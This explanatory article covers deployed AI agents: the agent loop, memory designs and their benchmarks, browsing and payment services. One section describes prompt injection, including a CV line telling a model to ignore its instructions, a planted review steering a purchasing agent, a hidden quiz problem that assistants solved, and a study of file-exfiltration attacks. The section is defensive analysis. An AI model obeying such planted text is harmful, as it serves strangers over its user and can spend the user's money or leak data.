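# Memory, browser use and payments in deployed AI agents

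## What an AI agent is, and what memory, a browser and a means of payment add

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is done. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A chatbot built on such a model can explain how to reorder printer ink, while an agent can place the order if other software lets it look up what the office bought before, operate a web browser and pay.

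ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public after its release in November 2022. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, divide the systems that followed into agents that called outside software when a task required it, and later systems that keep files, browsers and reusable procedures in a lasting workspace.

The manager of a small office that uses a set of ink cartridges every month might ask an agent to buy the next set for no more than $60. The agent needs last month's order, which records the cartridge model and the shop, access to the shop's website, where it can check the price and fill a basket, and authority to spend up to $60. Even for a routine purchase, a wrong guess costs the office money or leaves it with cartridges that do not fit the printer.

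### The agent loop

A language model takes text in and gives text out. It cannot open a web page or charge a card. The harness does that: the ordinary software around the model that runs its actions, stores its data and enforces limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the same cycle serves for buying ink:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools available, and the manager's request.
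2. The model processes the prompt and generates text, which is either a final message to the manager or a request to use a tool. Here it requests the shop's page for a certain cartridge.
3. The harness picks the request out of the model's output and carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt as more text, say a product name, a price of $27.50 and the words "in stock".
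5. The model processes the whole prompt again, now slightly longer, and generates its next request. The cycle ends when its output contains a message to the manager and no further request.

A tool, as Willison, in *How coding agents work*, defines it, is a function that the harness makes available to the model. Willison's example is a weather lookup. The instructions tell the model to write a short tagged phrase with the name of a city whenever it needs the weather. The model writes the phrase for San Francisco, the harness spots it and runs the lookup, and the next prompt contains "61°, Partly cloudy". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reduces every tool to the same shape: a name and an input go in, and a string of text comes out. (Screenshots are a partial exception, but the software converts images into the same kind of numerical units as words before the model processes them.)

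This uniformity is convenient for developers but carries some risk for users, because a request to pay $60 has the same form as a request for the weather. Either the model's training or the harness has to make the system treat the payment more carefully, and only the harness can guarantee that it does. If the $60 ceiling is only stated in the prompt, the model will probably respect it, but a harness that checks the amount will block a payment of $61 whatever the model has written.

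FAU's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from a university security club, writes the loop in six lines of code and then lists what else a working harness controls: which tools exist, which actions need a person's approval, what the model receives when a tool fails, and when the loop stops. The bare loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools, which is not guaranteed to happen, so harnesses add a maximum number of steps, a time limit or a budget.

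The growing prompt must also fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text that any model can read at one time. Developers measure it in tokens (words or fragments of words, each represented by a number). The window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. When the prompt in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version of what has happened so far. This compression loses detail, which according to FAU is the usual reason an agent drops a constraint that its user stated forty steps earlier. In the office's case, that constraint could be the $60.

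A session is one continuous run of an agent. Its working text disappears afterward unless something saves it, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Willison explains that chatbot software makes a conversation appear continuous by resending the entire exchange with every new message. When the session ends, the resending stops. Anthropic instead uses "session" for a stored log of everything that happened, which a restarted harness can use to resume an interrupted job. Such a log can outlast the run, but it has no effect on the model until the harness copies some of it back into the context window.

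### Why memory, browsing and payment count as primitives

In software, a primitive is a basic component that many applications share. Most programmers use code written by others to store data on a disk or move it across a network, and spend their effort on what is specific to their program. Anthropic gives the example of the operating system's command for reading a file, which works the same way on a disk pack from the 1970s and on a modern drive.

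Amazon did much to establish the commercial use of the word "primitive". In its 2023 shareholder letter, Amazon quoted an internal document from 2003 that called primitives "the most foundational-level building blocks for software developers". Each was meant to do one thing very well, and developers were meant to combine them freely. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened its storage service in March 2006 and its computing service that August, and companies such as Airbnb and Pinterest grew using these services.

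Cloud companies now sell memory and browsers as separate parts for agents. AWS's 2025 *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (Preview) FAQs* describe a memory service and a browser that runs in AWS's data centres, and customers can use either one without the other. In *Building the agentic cloud*, Lu and Wang (2026) list memory and a browser among the "primitives" that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare provides for agents, along with search, voice and email.

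Payment came later. AWS released a trial version in May 2026, and AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) explains that without a shared service, developers would have to build custom billing connections and ways of managing credentials. Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (2026) reports that Preethi CN, an AWS director, said at the launch that agents find and combine services as they work, and that many of these services charge. AWS released the finished product in August. According to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), it enforces spending limits in the infrastructure, so the model does not control them. Cloudflare announced a wallet for agents the same month, which is listed in Jones, Samborski and Liao's *Everything we launched during Agents Week*.

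The word "primitive" does not fit AWS's payment service very well by Amazon's own 2003 definition, which required developers to split any component that could be split. The service bundles access to a wallet, the transaction itself, spending rules and record-keeping. "Primitive" is still a fair name in the looser sense of a general part that agents for buying ink, arranging travel and doing research can all use. The label does not guarantee that a component will be widely adopted. Amazon recalled in its 2026 letter to shareholders that the original plan for AWS had listed payments alongside storage, computing and "human intelligence". Storage and computing became central to the business, but other items on the list did not succeed.

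The case for each part is clearest from what an agent cannot do when it is missing.

Without persistent memory (information saved outside the model and available to it in later sessions), "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic wrote in a passage that VentureBeat quoted. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a programming assistant that has to rediscover a project's layout every Monday and then retries the repair that crashed the software on Friday. The ink agent would have to ask the manager which cartridge the printer takes, or guess, and it could repeat in April the mistaken order that the office sent back in March. The manager could paste the old order into each new request, but would then be keeping track of past orders for the agent.

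An agent without a browser can still buy from a shop that accepts orders directly from other programs. But many shops have only a website, with menus, pictures and buttons meant for human customers. Lu and Wang write that agents are "still browsing an Internet that was built for people". A model with no access to live pages can only get the price of a cartridge from its training data, and that price may be years old.

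Without a means of payment, the agent fills the basket and stops at the checkout, where the manager takes over. Some offices may prefer this. Typing the company card number into the prompt lets the agent pay, but it could then spend more than it is authorized to. The card might allow $5,000 on anything when the manager agreed only to $60 on ink. A mandate, a signed record of what an agent is allowed to buy or pay, is meant to hold the agent to what the manager approved.

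### Prompt injection

An agent that reads web pages reads text written by strangers. Some of that text may be prompt injection, which makes the agent follow someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. On the ink shop's site, a similar sentence in a product review might direct purchasing agents to a $58 set of cartridges when the right set costs $30, and a $60 limit would not stop the purchase.

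*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which Howard's team gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software that extracted the document's text. Both assistants noted that something about the document was odd, then solved the hidden problem correctly. A single quiz can't show how often prompt injection works, but it does show that noticing strange text and declining to act on it are separate abilities.

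The cause is how a model receives its input. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", so the manager's request, the harness's rules and the shop's web page reach the model as one stream. David C contrasts this with databases, which were vulnerable for years to a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers learned to send their own commands to the database separately from the data, so that the database could never execute the data. A language model has no separate input for data and predicts the next token from all the text so far.

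Developers label the parts of the text a model reads. In Codex, each item carries a role that indicates how much weight it should have. Agents commonly have a further role for the output of tools, including web pages, which the model should use as information and never obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels determine how a model represents text internally. They placed identical passages under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Then they took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' words as tool output. If labels governed the model's processing, the classifier should have reported tool output almost every time. Instead, across four openly available models, it put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 percent and that of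 tool output at no more than 20 percent, so the models still represented text that sounded like a user's as user text despite its label.

Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the command stayed the same while its framing varied. The success rate rose from 2 percent where the command registered least as user text to 70 percent where it registered most. The four models in the relabelling test were of moderate size, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. Ye and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested ignored ordinary fake commands at least 98 percent of the time. They attribute this to the models having learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones.

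Experts disagree about whether prompt injection can be fixed. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never eliminate it as they could SQL injection. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (June 2026), Poireault reported a similar view from Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP, who called it an "unresolved problem". Ye and colleagues locate the fault in how present models represent roles, and leave open whether different training or design could produce firm boundaries. David C advises developers to put the important limits in ordinary software, which does the same thing every time, and let the model work inside them. This advice applies whether or not the problem can be fixed.

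### Hashes and digital signatures

Such software can use cryptography to tell the manager's real approval from text that resembles it. A hash is a short number computed from a message. The same message always gives the same hash, while any change to the message should give a different one. A digital signature is a value made from that hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. In a simplified example with small numbers, the message is INK 60. The office computes its hash by adding the letters' places in the alphabet (9 + 14 + 11) to the amount, which gives 94, then dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, 28. The office's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the office raises 28 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 19. The shop receives INK 60 with the signature 19, raises 19 to the power 3, divides by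 33 and gets a remainder of 28, which matches the hash of the message. If somebody changes the order to INK 90, its hash becomes 25 and the check fails.

Anyone could break this toy version, because the secret key is easy to work out from a number as small as 33, and INK 93 has the same hash as INK 60. Real systems use keys far too large to work out this way, and hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs.

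The signature check is arithmetic, so text on a web page cannot change its result. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed that exact message. If the ink agent can use the key freely and text in a product review hijacks the agent, it can sign the wrong order and the signature will still be valid. Anthropic deals with the same danger for passwords and access tokens by keeping them in a vault that the model's code cannot reach, and a separate program fetches them when a tool needs them. A copied signature also remains valid, so payment messages include a serial number or an expiry date in the signed text to prevent a shop from presenting one approval for $60 twice.

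## How an agent writes, stores and recalls memories

An agent with persistent memory needs one procedure for saving information after a session and another for finding it before the next. Two formulas describe the cycle:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, session record)

cₜ = R(Mₜ₋₁, request)

Mₜ is the memory store after session t. When the office manager asks for ink in May, the read function R searches Mₜ₋₁, the store left by April's session, and selects c, the text that the harness copies into the context window. After the purchase, the update function U takes Mₜ₋₁ and the record of the May session and produces Mₜ, the store for June.

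Du defines the same two functions for single steps instead of whole sessions, since an agent may look something up or save a note halfway through a job. In a well-designed system, U merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries as well as adding them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into formation, which selects what to save from the session, and evolution, which fits the selection into what the store already holds.

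The two functions also affect each other, because what R retrieves shapes what the agent does, and U works from the record of what the agent did. If the agent saves the wrong cartridge number in April, it may order that cartridge in May, and the memory store will then contain two records supporting the wrong number.

### Facts, experiences, procedures and weights

A factual memory might be "the office printer is a Model 300". An experience records an event, such as the agent ordering the standard cartridge in March and the manager sending it back because the office needed the large one. A procedural memory holds the steps of a task, such as opening the shop's reorder page, checking the cartridge number and comparing the total with $60. Du uses psychologists' terms for the first two, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for experiences, and shows how episodes can become a fact. In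 Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and those three episodes become the fact that the user prefers the day before the month. Most systems turn episodes into facts only when a developer's rule or a prompt triggers it. Du's clearest example of procedural memory is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves each routine that works as runnable code, with a description for finding it later.

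All of these are text or code outside the model. A developer could instead try to store the fact about the office's printer in the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, explain why few do. Repeated training on new data takes a lot of computation and tends to erase older knowledge. Editing a few chosen weights takes less computation, but the change barely spreads to related facts, so a model edited to associate the office with a Model 300 might still recommend the Model 200's ink.

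Weights are also hard to inspect. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, find that external memory gives the strongest support for tracing where a memory came from, controlling who can use it and proving its deletion, while memory inside the model gives the weakest. If an agent has stored a printer model in a file, a manager can delete that sentence, but nobody can identify the weight that holds the same fact. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, also count a model's temporary internal states as internal memory, including the cached calculations that save it from reprocessing the same text.

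### Keeping the full history

The simplest design stores every past message and includes all of them in each new request, so the agent doesn't have to choose which ones to recall. This works until the history outgrows the context window. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) used test conversations that averaged about 26,000 tokens, and a 200,000-token window could hold seven of them. Larger windows postpone the limit, but the model has to process the whole history again for every request. Du also notes that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end.

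When the context window fills, the harness can drop the oldest messages or summarise them, and each summary loses more detail. Du gives the example of an agent told on its first day never to call a company's live database directly. That instruction may survive one summary but tends to be lost by the third. Du recommends also keeping the raw records in a separate store.

### Extracting facts: Mem0

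Mem0, an open-source memory system, saves short facts instead of whole conversations. It finds them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that a model computes from text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

1. After each exchange between user and assistant, a language model receives the exchange, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation. It extracts the facts that seem worth keeping.
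2. For each new fact, the software finds the ten stored memories with the most similar embeddings.
3. The model compares the new fact with those ten and chooses an operation: add it, use it to extend an existing memory, delete a memory that it contradicts, or change nothing.

The agent later uses the same kind of similarity search to find memories for a request, but the most similar memory may not be the most useful. Du points out that a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share hardly any meaning with the question. Some systems therefore have a model rewrite the request before searching, or combine the similarity score with keywords and dates.

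### A retrieval that picks the wrong printer

Suppose the ink agent's store holds four memories, and R returns the two most similar to the request "Order ink for the office printer". Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, which stand roughly for printers, ink and general office business. The request's embedding is (2, 2, 1).

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so the request has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. For the January memory in the table, the sum of the products is 2×6 + 2×3 + 1×2 = 20 and the length is 7, so its similarity to the request is 20 ÷ (3 × 7) ≈ 0.95.

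| Memory | Written | Embedding | Sum of products | Length | Similarity to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The office printer is a Model 200, so order Model 200 ink." | January | (6, 3, 2) | 20 | 7 | 0.95 |
| "Buy two cartridges a month from the usual shop." | February | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| "The Model 300 came today and the old machine is gone." | September | (4, 0, 3) | 11 | 5 | 0.73 |
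| "Send invoices by email." | October | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

R returns the January and February memories, and the agent orders two cartridges for a printer that the office no longer owns. At $27.50 each they cost $55, so the order is within the $60 limit and goes through. R's scores are calculated correctly, but they measure only how closely a memory resembles the request, not whether it is still true. The January memory scores high because it mentions both the printer and ink. Deleting everything older than six months would remove the January memory, but also the February instruction.

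A better remedy is to give each memory a status. When the September memory arrives, U compares it with the stored memories. Its similarity is 30 ÷ (5 × 7) = 0.86 to the January memory and 0.67 to the February one, so the outdated January memory ranks first. A language model then checks whether the January and September memories conflict. Since the old machine is gone, U marks the January memory as superseded. R excludes superseded memories before ranking the rest, so the next request for ink returns the February and September memories, and the agent looks for Model 300 cartridges.

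Mem0's basic version would delete the January memory at this point. Chhikara and colleagues describe a variant that stores memories as a graph and marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them, so that the system can still reason about the past. The office might need the old entry to find out which ink it bought last spring, or might want to reinstate it if the new printer is returned. Marking works only if U detects the conflict. If the September note had read only "The Model 300 came today", the model could not have determined whether the office now had two printers.

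### A small core and an archive: MemGPT

MemGPT, now called Letta, always keeps the most important facts in the context window, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. It borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its much larger disk. Du describes three layers: a main memory inside the context window, a searchable database of past messages, and an archive that the agent searches by embedding. The ink agent might keep the printer model and the monthly limit in main memory, and two years of old orders in the archive.

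The model manages these layers itself, using one tool to add a line to the core and another to search the archive. The archive is useful only if the model searches it, so the design depends on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the prompt documents the tools. An error in the core is worse than one in the archive because the model receives it in every session. Agentic Memory, a more recent approach, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to store, retrieve, summarise and discard information. According to Du, the trained model began to summarise before its context window was full, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

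*Hippocampus* (2026) describes MemoryOS, which divides memory into three layers: a short-term layer for the current conversation, a middle layer for summaries by topic, and a third for lasting profiles of the user and the agent.

### Graphs: HippoRAG 2 and Graphiti

Similarity search compares the request with each memory separately, so it can miss an answer that depends on two memories together, such as "Reception uses the Model 300" and "The Model 300 takes cartridge 62". A graph stores the connection between such memories. In HippoRAG 2, built by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, a language model turns each passage into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Model 300, takes, cartridge 62). Subjects and objects become points in the graph, and relations become the lines between them. The software also adds lines between phrases with very similar embeddings, such as "reception"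 and "front desk", and links every original passage to the phrases it contains.

To answer a request for ink for the front desk, the system finds the triples whose embeddings best match the request and has a model discard the irrelevant ones. It then runs Personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's method for ranking web pages. The algorithm ranks passages by how often a walker would visit them if it started at the matching phrases and passages, followed lines at random, and kept jumping back to the start. The walker can get from "front desk" to "reception", then to "Model 300", and then to the passage about cartridge 62, which mentions neither the front desk nor reception.

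An earlier version of HippoRAG searched mainly by names and short phrases, which lost context and made it worse at simple questions. The later version addressed this by linking whole passages into the graph. Both versions depend on the model that extracts the triples. If it misses the link between the Model 300 and its cartridge, the walk has no path to follow. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) attributes many errors in such systems to extraction rather than the graph search. The walk also doesn't favour current facts over outdated ones.

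*ElephantBroker* (2026) lists three levels in Graphiti, the graph engine behind the memory service Zep: raw messages; the people, things and facts extracted from them; and summaries of clusters of related items. Each fact carries four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system added it and when the system retired it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes this distinction between valid time and recording time as critical for agents.

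Suppose an office replaced its printer on 3 September and the manager told the agent about it on 20 September. For the stored fact "the office printer is a Model 200", valid time ends on 3 September, when the fact stopped being true, and recording time ends on 20 September, when the agent learned of the change. An order for Model 200 ink on 10 September was wrong for the office but consistent with the agent's memory that day. If the memory store kept only one of these dates, nobody could later tell whether the agent had ignored the change or had not been told about it.

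Graphiti searches by embedding, by keyword and by following links in the graph. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* says it correctly answers where a user lived in February even after the user has moved. But *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) says that Zep, which is built on Graphiti, records time but ignores it during retrieval. Both papers accept that Graphiti stores the dates, but they disagree about whether retrieval uses them. An end date keeps facts in the right order only if the search filters by it.

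### Files that the agent edits

Anthropic's service for running agents, Claude Managed Agents, keeps memories as text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that appears to the agent as a folder. The harness adds a short note about the folder to the prompt, and the agent reads and writes there with the same tools it uses for other files. The agent recalls memories by opening files that look relevant, and it can update one just by changing "Model 200" to "Model 300" in a file about the printer. A developer or the manager can read and correct the same file.

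In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic justifies the design by its finding, from internal tests, that agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already have. The approach fails when the agent does not open the right file, or when it creates a second file on the same subject, such as a printer, and leaves the first one in place. A store that reaches 10,000 memories accepts no new ones, although the agent can still read and edit those it has. Developers who want to hold the data themselves can use a separate memory tool from Anthropic, in which Claude issues commands and the developer's application carries them out on its own files or database.

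### Consolidation and "dreaming"

An agent that saves notes while it works rarely reviews all of them, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up over many sessions. Cleaning these up is called consolidation. Anthropic announced its version, called "dreaming", as a research preview in May 2026.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, called a dream, in which a Claude model reads one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it found across sessions. For the ink agent, a dream over a year of orders might reduce twelve notes about deliveries to one, remove the entry for the Model 200, and add that the shop usually runs out of black ink in the last week of the month. A dream usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The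 developer pays for the tokens, so the cost grows with the number and length of the transcripts.

A dream leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can compare it with the new one and discard the new one. This matters because a dream is another rewrite by a language model and, like a summary, can lose a rare instruction. Du calls this kind of consolidation fragile and hard to validate. Developers can give a dream general guidance, such as which topics to focus on, but telling it to change a particular sentence usually has no effect, and Anthropic recommends editing the file instead. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can also let dreaming update memory automatically on a schedule. This saves work, but developers no longer review the changes before they take effect.

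### Permissions, versions and rollback

Memory that several agents share needs the same controls as any shared database. In Claude Managed Agents, a session can have up to eight memory stores, each either read-only or writable. The office could put its purchasing rules in a read-only store and let the agent keep its notes on shops and deliveries in a writable one. The file system blocks changes to the read-only store, so the agent can't rewrite the $60 limit, but this doesn't stop it from spending more than the limit allows.

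Every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can alter, and Anthropic's *Memory Versions* specifies that the version identifies who made the change. If the agent orders the wrong cartridge, the developer can trace the cartridge number in memory back to the session that wrote it. To roll back a memory, the developer retrieves an earlier version and writes its content back as the newest one, since no single command does this. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and keeps recent versions of a memory still in use for longer. If a password ends up in a memory, the developer can erase the content from past versions without erasing the record of who wrote to the file and when.

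Two agents may try to edit the same memory at the same time. To avoid losing a change, an agent's software can send the SHA-256 hash of the text it last read along with its edit. If the stored text no longer has that hash, another agent has changed it, and the service refuses the edit until the software has read the new text.

Rollback repairs only the memory it is applied to. Other memories may already repeat the mistake, and the ink is still on its way.

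### Memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The consumer assistants combine several of these designs. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, was a list of separate notes that the model wrote during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember that". OpenAI's *Dreaming* says these notes went out of date, and a company statement quoted by Thurrott adds that they could contradict one another. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a background process, also called "dreaming", that drew on past chats. In June 2026 it began releasing a much-expanded version that can work without the list. The process rewrites memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

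According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It searches the history only when the context seems likely to help. Users can read a summary of what it has remembered, though the summary omits some details. Where the option is available, they can also go back to the older list.

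Gemini also has a Memory setting that lets it refer to earlier chats and generate "personalised insights" from them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026. Instructions that a user has asked it to save are separate and remain until the user deletes them. According to Google's page about personalisation, Gemini determines whether the instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with an answer. Memory of past chats began as a feature for paying subscribers, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users outside Europe were getting it too. For longer tasks, Gemini also saves text files and code on a remote computer, which is closer to the file-based design.

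Claude's app has moved in the opposite direction from ChatGPT. It used to summarise a user's conversations once every 24 hours, and some business customers still have that version. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the replacement, which saves individual topics during the chat, so a changed deadline is available in the next conversation. Each project has its own memory, and users on paid plans can also have Claude search their old chats. Claude does not save financial account numbers to memory, even when a user asks it to, so a manager could not store the company's bank account number there for later purchases.

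## How much memory helps, and whether users can control it

Developers of memory systems usually test their own products using different models, prompts and questions, so their published scores can't show which design works best. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems under the same conditions. Mila, a Canadian research institute, built the set of ten tests with funding from Mozilla. The tests cover accuracy, cost, privacy and users' control over stored memories.

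### One agent model, six ways of remembering

The comparison included three published systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2) and MilaMem, a prototype the team built for the study. MilaMem stores each message as written, finds it by keywords and embeddings, and marks outdated records as superseded. The team also tested an agent with no memory, and one whose harness copied the most recent history into the context window up to a fixed limit. All six setups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent model, without step-by-step reasoning. An older model, GPT-4o mini, graded most of the answers.

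Four of the tests consist of questions about earlier conversations. LoCoMo has ten long conversations and 1,540 questions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of many sessions. BEAM's conversations run to a million tokens in this comparison. STALE tests whether an agent notices that a stored fact is out of date. The last two columns of the table give the average cost per LongMemEval question.

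| System | LoCoMo (% correct) | LongMemEval (% correct) | BEAM, 1 million tokens (% correct) | STALE (% correct) | Agent's tokens | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 344 | 2 |
| History in context | 93.8 | 51.0 | 29.9 | 69.8 | 127,328 | 3 |
| Mem0 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 48.3 | 1,815 | 813 |
| Letta | 74.2 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 3,098 | 106 |
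| HippoRAG 2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 6,537 | 1,533 |
| MilaMem | 81.6 | 73.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 4,155 | 571 |

Any form of memory was much better than none on these tests, but the smaller differences between systems mean little. The team ran each configuration once and did not check the grading model against human graders. It also developed MilaMem on some of the same families of tests. LoCoMo's grading was lenient enough to pass an answer with a date off by up to 14 days, or with only one correct item from a list. An agent that remembered one of the two cartridges an office needs might pass this test and still place the wrong order.

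### Long context compared with memory systems

Placing the history in the context window gave the best score on LoCoMo but the worst of any memory method, 30 percent, on the million-token BEAM test. One reason is that a fixed limit kept the BEAM prompts to an average of about 122,000 tokens, so most of each conversation never reached the model. The BEAM score therefore doesn't show what a model could do with the full million tokens in its window.

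The limit can't explain the result on LongMemEval, though. There the prompt contained at least some of the relevant evidence for 94 percent of questions, yet the model answered only 51 percent correctly. With Mem0, which reduced the prompt to about 1,800 tokens, it answered 71 percent correctly. The model seems to have had trouble finding the relevant evidence in so much text.

STALE gave the opposite result, with the history in context scoring well above every memory system. A full history preserves the order of events, which helps a model work out which of two conflicting statements is current. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 memory systems and found that raw history beat most of them on questions that depend on time. No design was best for every kind of work. Graph-based systems handled changed facts most reliably, but highly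 structured systems could take orders of magnitude longer to build their indexes, without a matching gain in accuracy.

Memory systems also make most of their own model calls while storing the history. On LongMemEval, an agent with the history in context spent about 2.6 cents per question on the model, against at most 0.14 cents with a memory system, but those figures leave out the memory systems' own calls. The running times include them. HippoRAG 2 needed more than 25 minutes per question on LongMemEval, where every question comes with a new history to store, but only 4.3 seconds on LoCoMo, where about 150 questions share each conversation. Mem0 needed 3.2 seconds on LoCoMo. A memory system is therefore more worthwhile when an agent consults the same history many times.

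The office that buys ink once a month may not need a memory system. In a shopping test described below, agents produced an average of 41,500 tokens over six purchases. At that rate, a year of monthly orders would come to about 83,000 tokens, so a 200,000-token context window could hold the complete record for more than two years. A short file with the printer model and the last few orders would use fewer tokens.

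### From recalling a fact to acting on it

An agent might also use memory to get better at its work. HEAMS tests this with 828 problems in three series: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, and choosing the right software function for a request. After each problem, the agent receives the correct answer and can save what it has learned. Memory made almost no difference. The agent solved 80.4 percent of the problems without it. No memory system raised that by more than 1.33 percentage points, and Mem0 lowered it slightly. This may be partly because the agent without memory already got 91 percent of the software tasks right, and because the solution to one competition problem seldom helps with the next.

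*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a test in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In each of its 150 shopping tasks, an agent buys six related products in separate sessions. For example, after buying a television and a compact soundbar, it has to choose a wall mount. Three of the five options are compatible with its earlier purchases, and only one of those three also meets a further condition, such as having the highest rating. In one run, a keyword search of the agent's memory returned the compatibility rules but not the record that the soundbar was compact, and the agent bought a mount that the rules excluded.

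Agents completed all six purchases correctly in 0 to 13 percent of these tasks. The highest rate came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. When He and colleagues paired GPT-5-mini with each of nine memory and retrieval systems, none of the combinations completed a shopping task, though they got 27 to 56 percent of the individual purchases right. Memory helped more with web research, where a single step could produce over 120,000 tokens. Keyword search over past records raised GPT-5-mini's success rate there from 6 to 28 percent.

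In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) at Tampere University in Finland repeated the shopping test with newer models. They gave 40 of the tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task three times without memory and three times with each of Mem0, Hindsight and Acontext, for 1,440 runs in total. The models answered one question per purchase and did not operate a shop's website.

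Without memory, the models got an average of 23.8% of the steps right, or about 1.4 out of six purchases. Mem0 raised this to 31.6%, or 1.9 purchases, and Hindsight to 31.1%. Acontext reached 26.1%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that gain is statistically significant. The effect of memory varied widely between models. Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score, from 17.8% to 34.3%, but did not improve Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

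Even with Mem0, agents got all six purchases right in only 1.4 percent of runs, or 2.5 percent with three attempts at each task. Errors accumulate over long tasks, so an agent that got each purchase right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete all six only 53 percent of the time.

Retrieving more memories did not solve the problem. Acontext returned 14.7 records per run and Mem0 returned 11.4, but by an automatic estimate the models used only 15 percent of Acontext's records, compared with 84 percent of Mem0's when its retrieval worked. Acontext turns past sessions into descriptions of skills, which may give sound advice on how to compare televisions, for example, without recording which television the agent bought.

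Agents can fail even when they have the right records. He et al. gave agents the correct results of all earlier steps and a short explanation of how to do the work. Success on the shopping tasks rose by only 1.6 percentage points from a base of 1 percent. In mathematics, the same help raised success by 16 points from a base of 26 percent. Missing information was therefore part of the difficulty in mathematics, but most attempts still failed.

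STALE suggests that agents have more trouble using memories than finding them. MilaMem retrieved at least one relevant record for over 99 percent of its questions, yet the agent answered only 56 percent correctly. It did worst, at 43 percent, when the question assumed the outdated fact was still true. For example, a manager might write "order the usual Model 200 ink" after the office has bought a Model 300 printer. The agent has to recall the new printer, recognise that it conflicts with the request, and act on that conflict instead of on the manager's words. To answer "Which printer do we have?", it would only have to recall the new printer.

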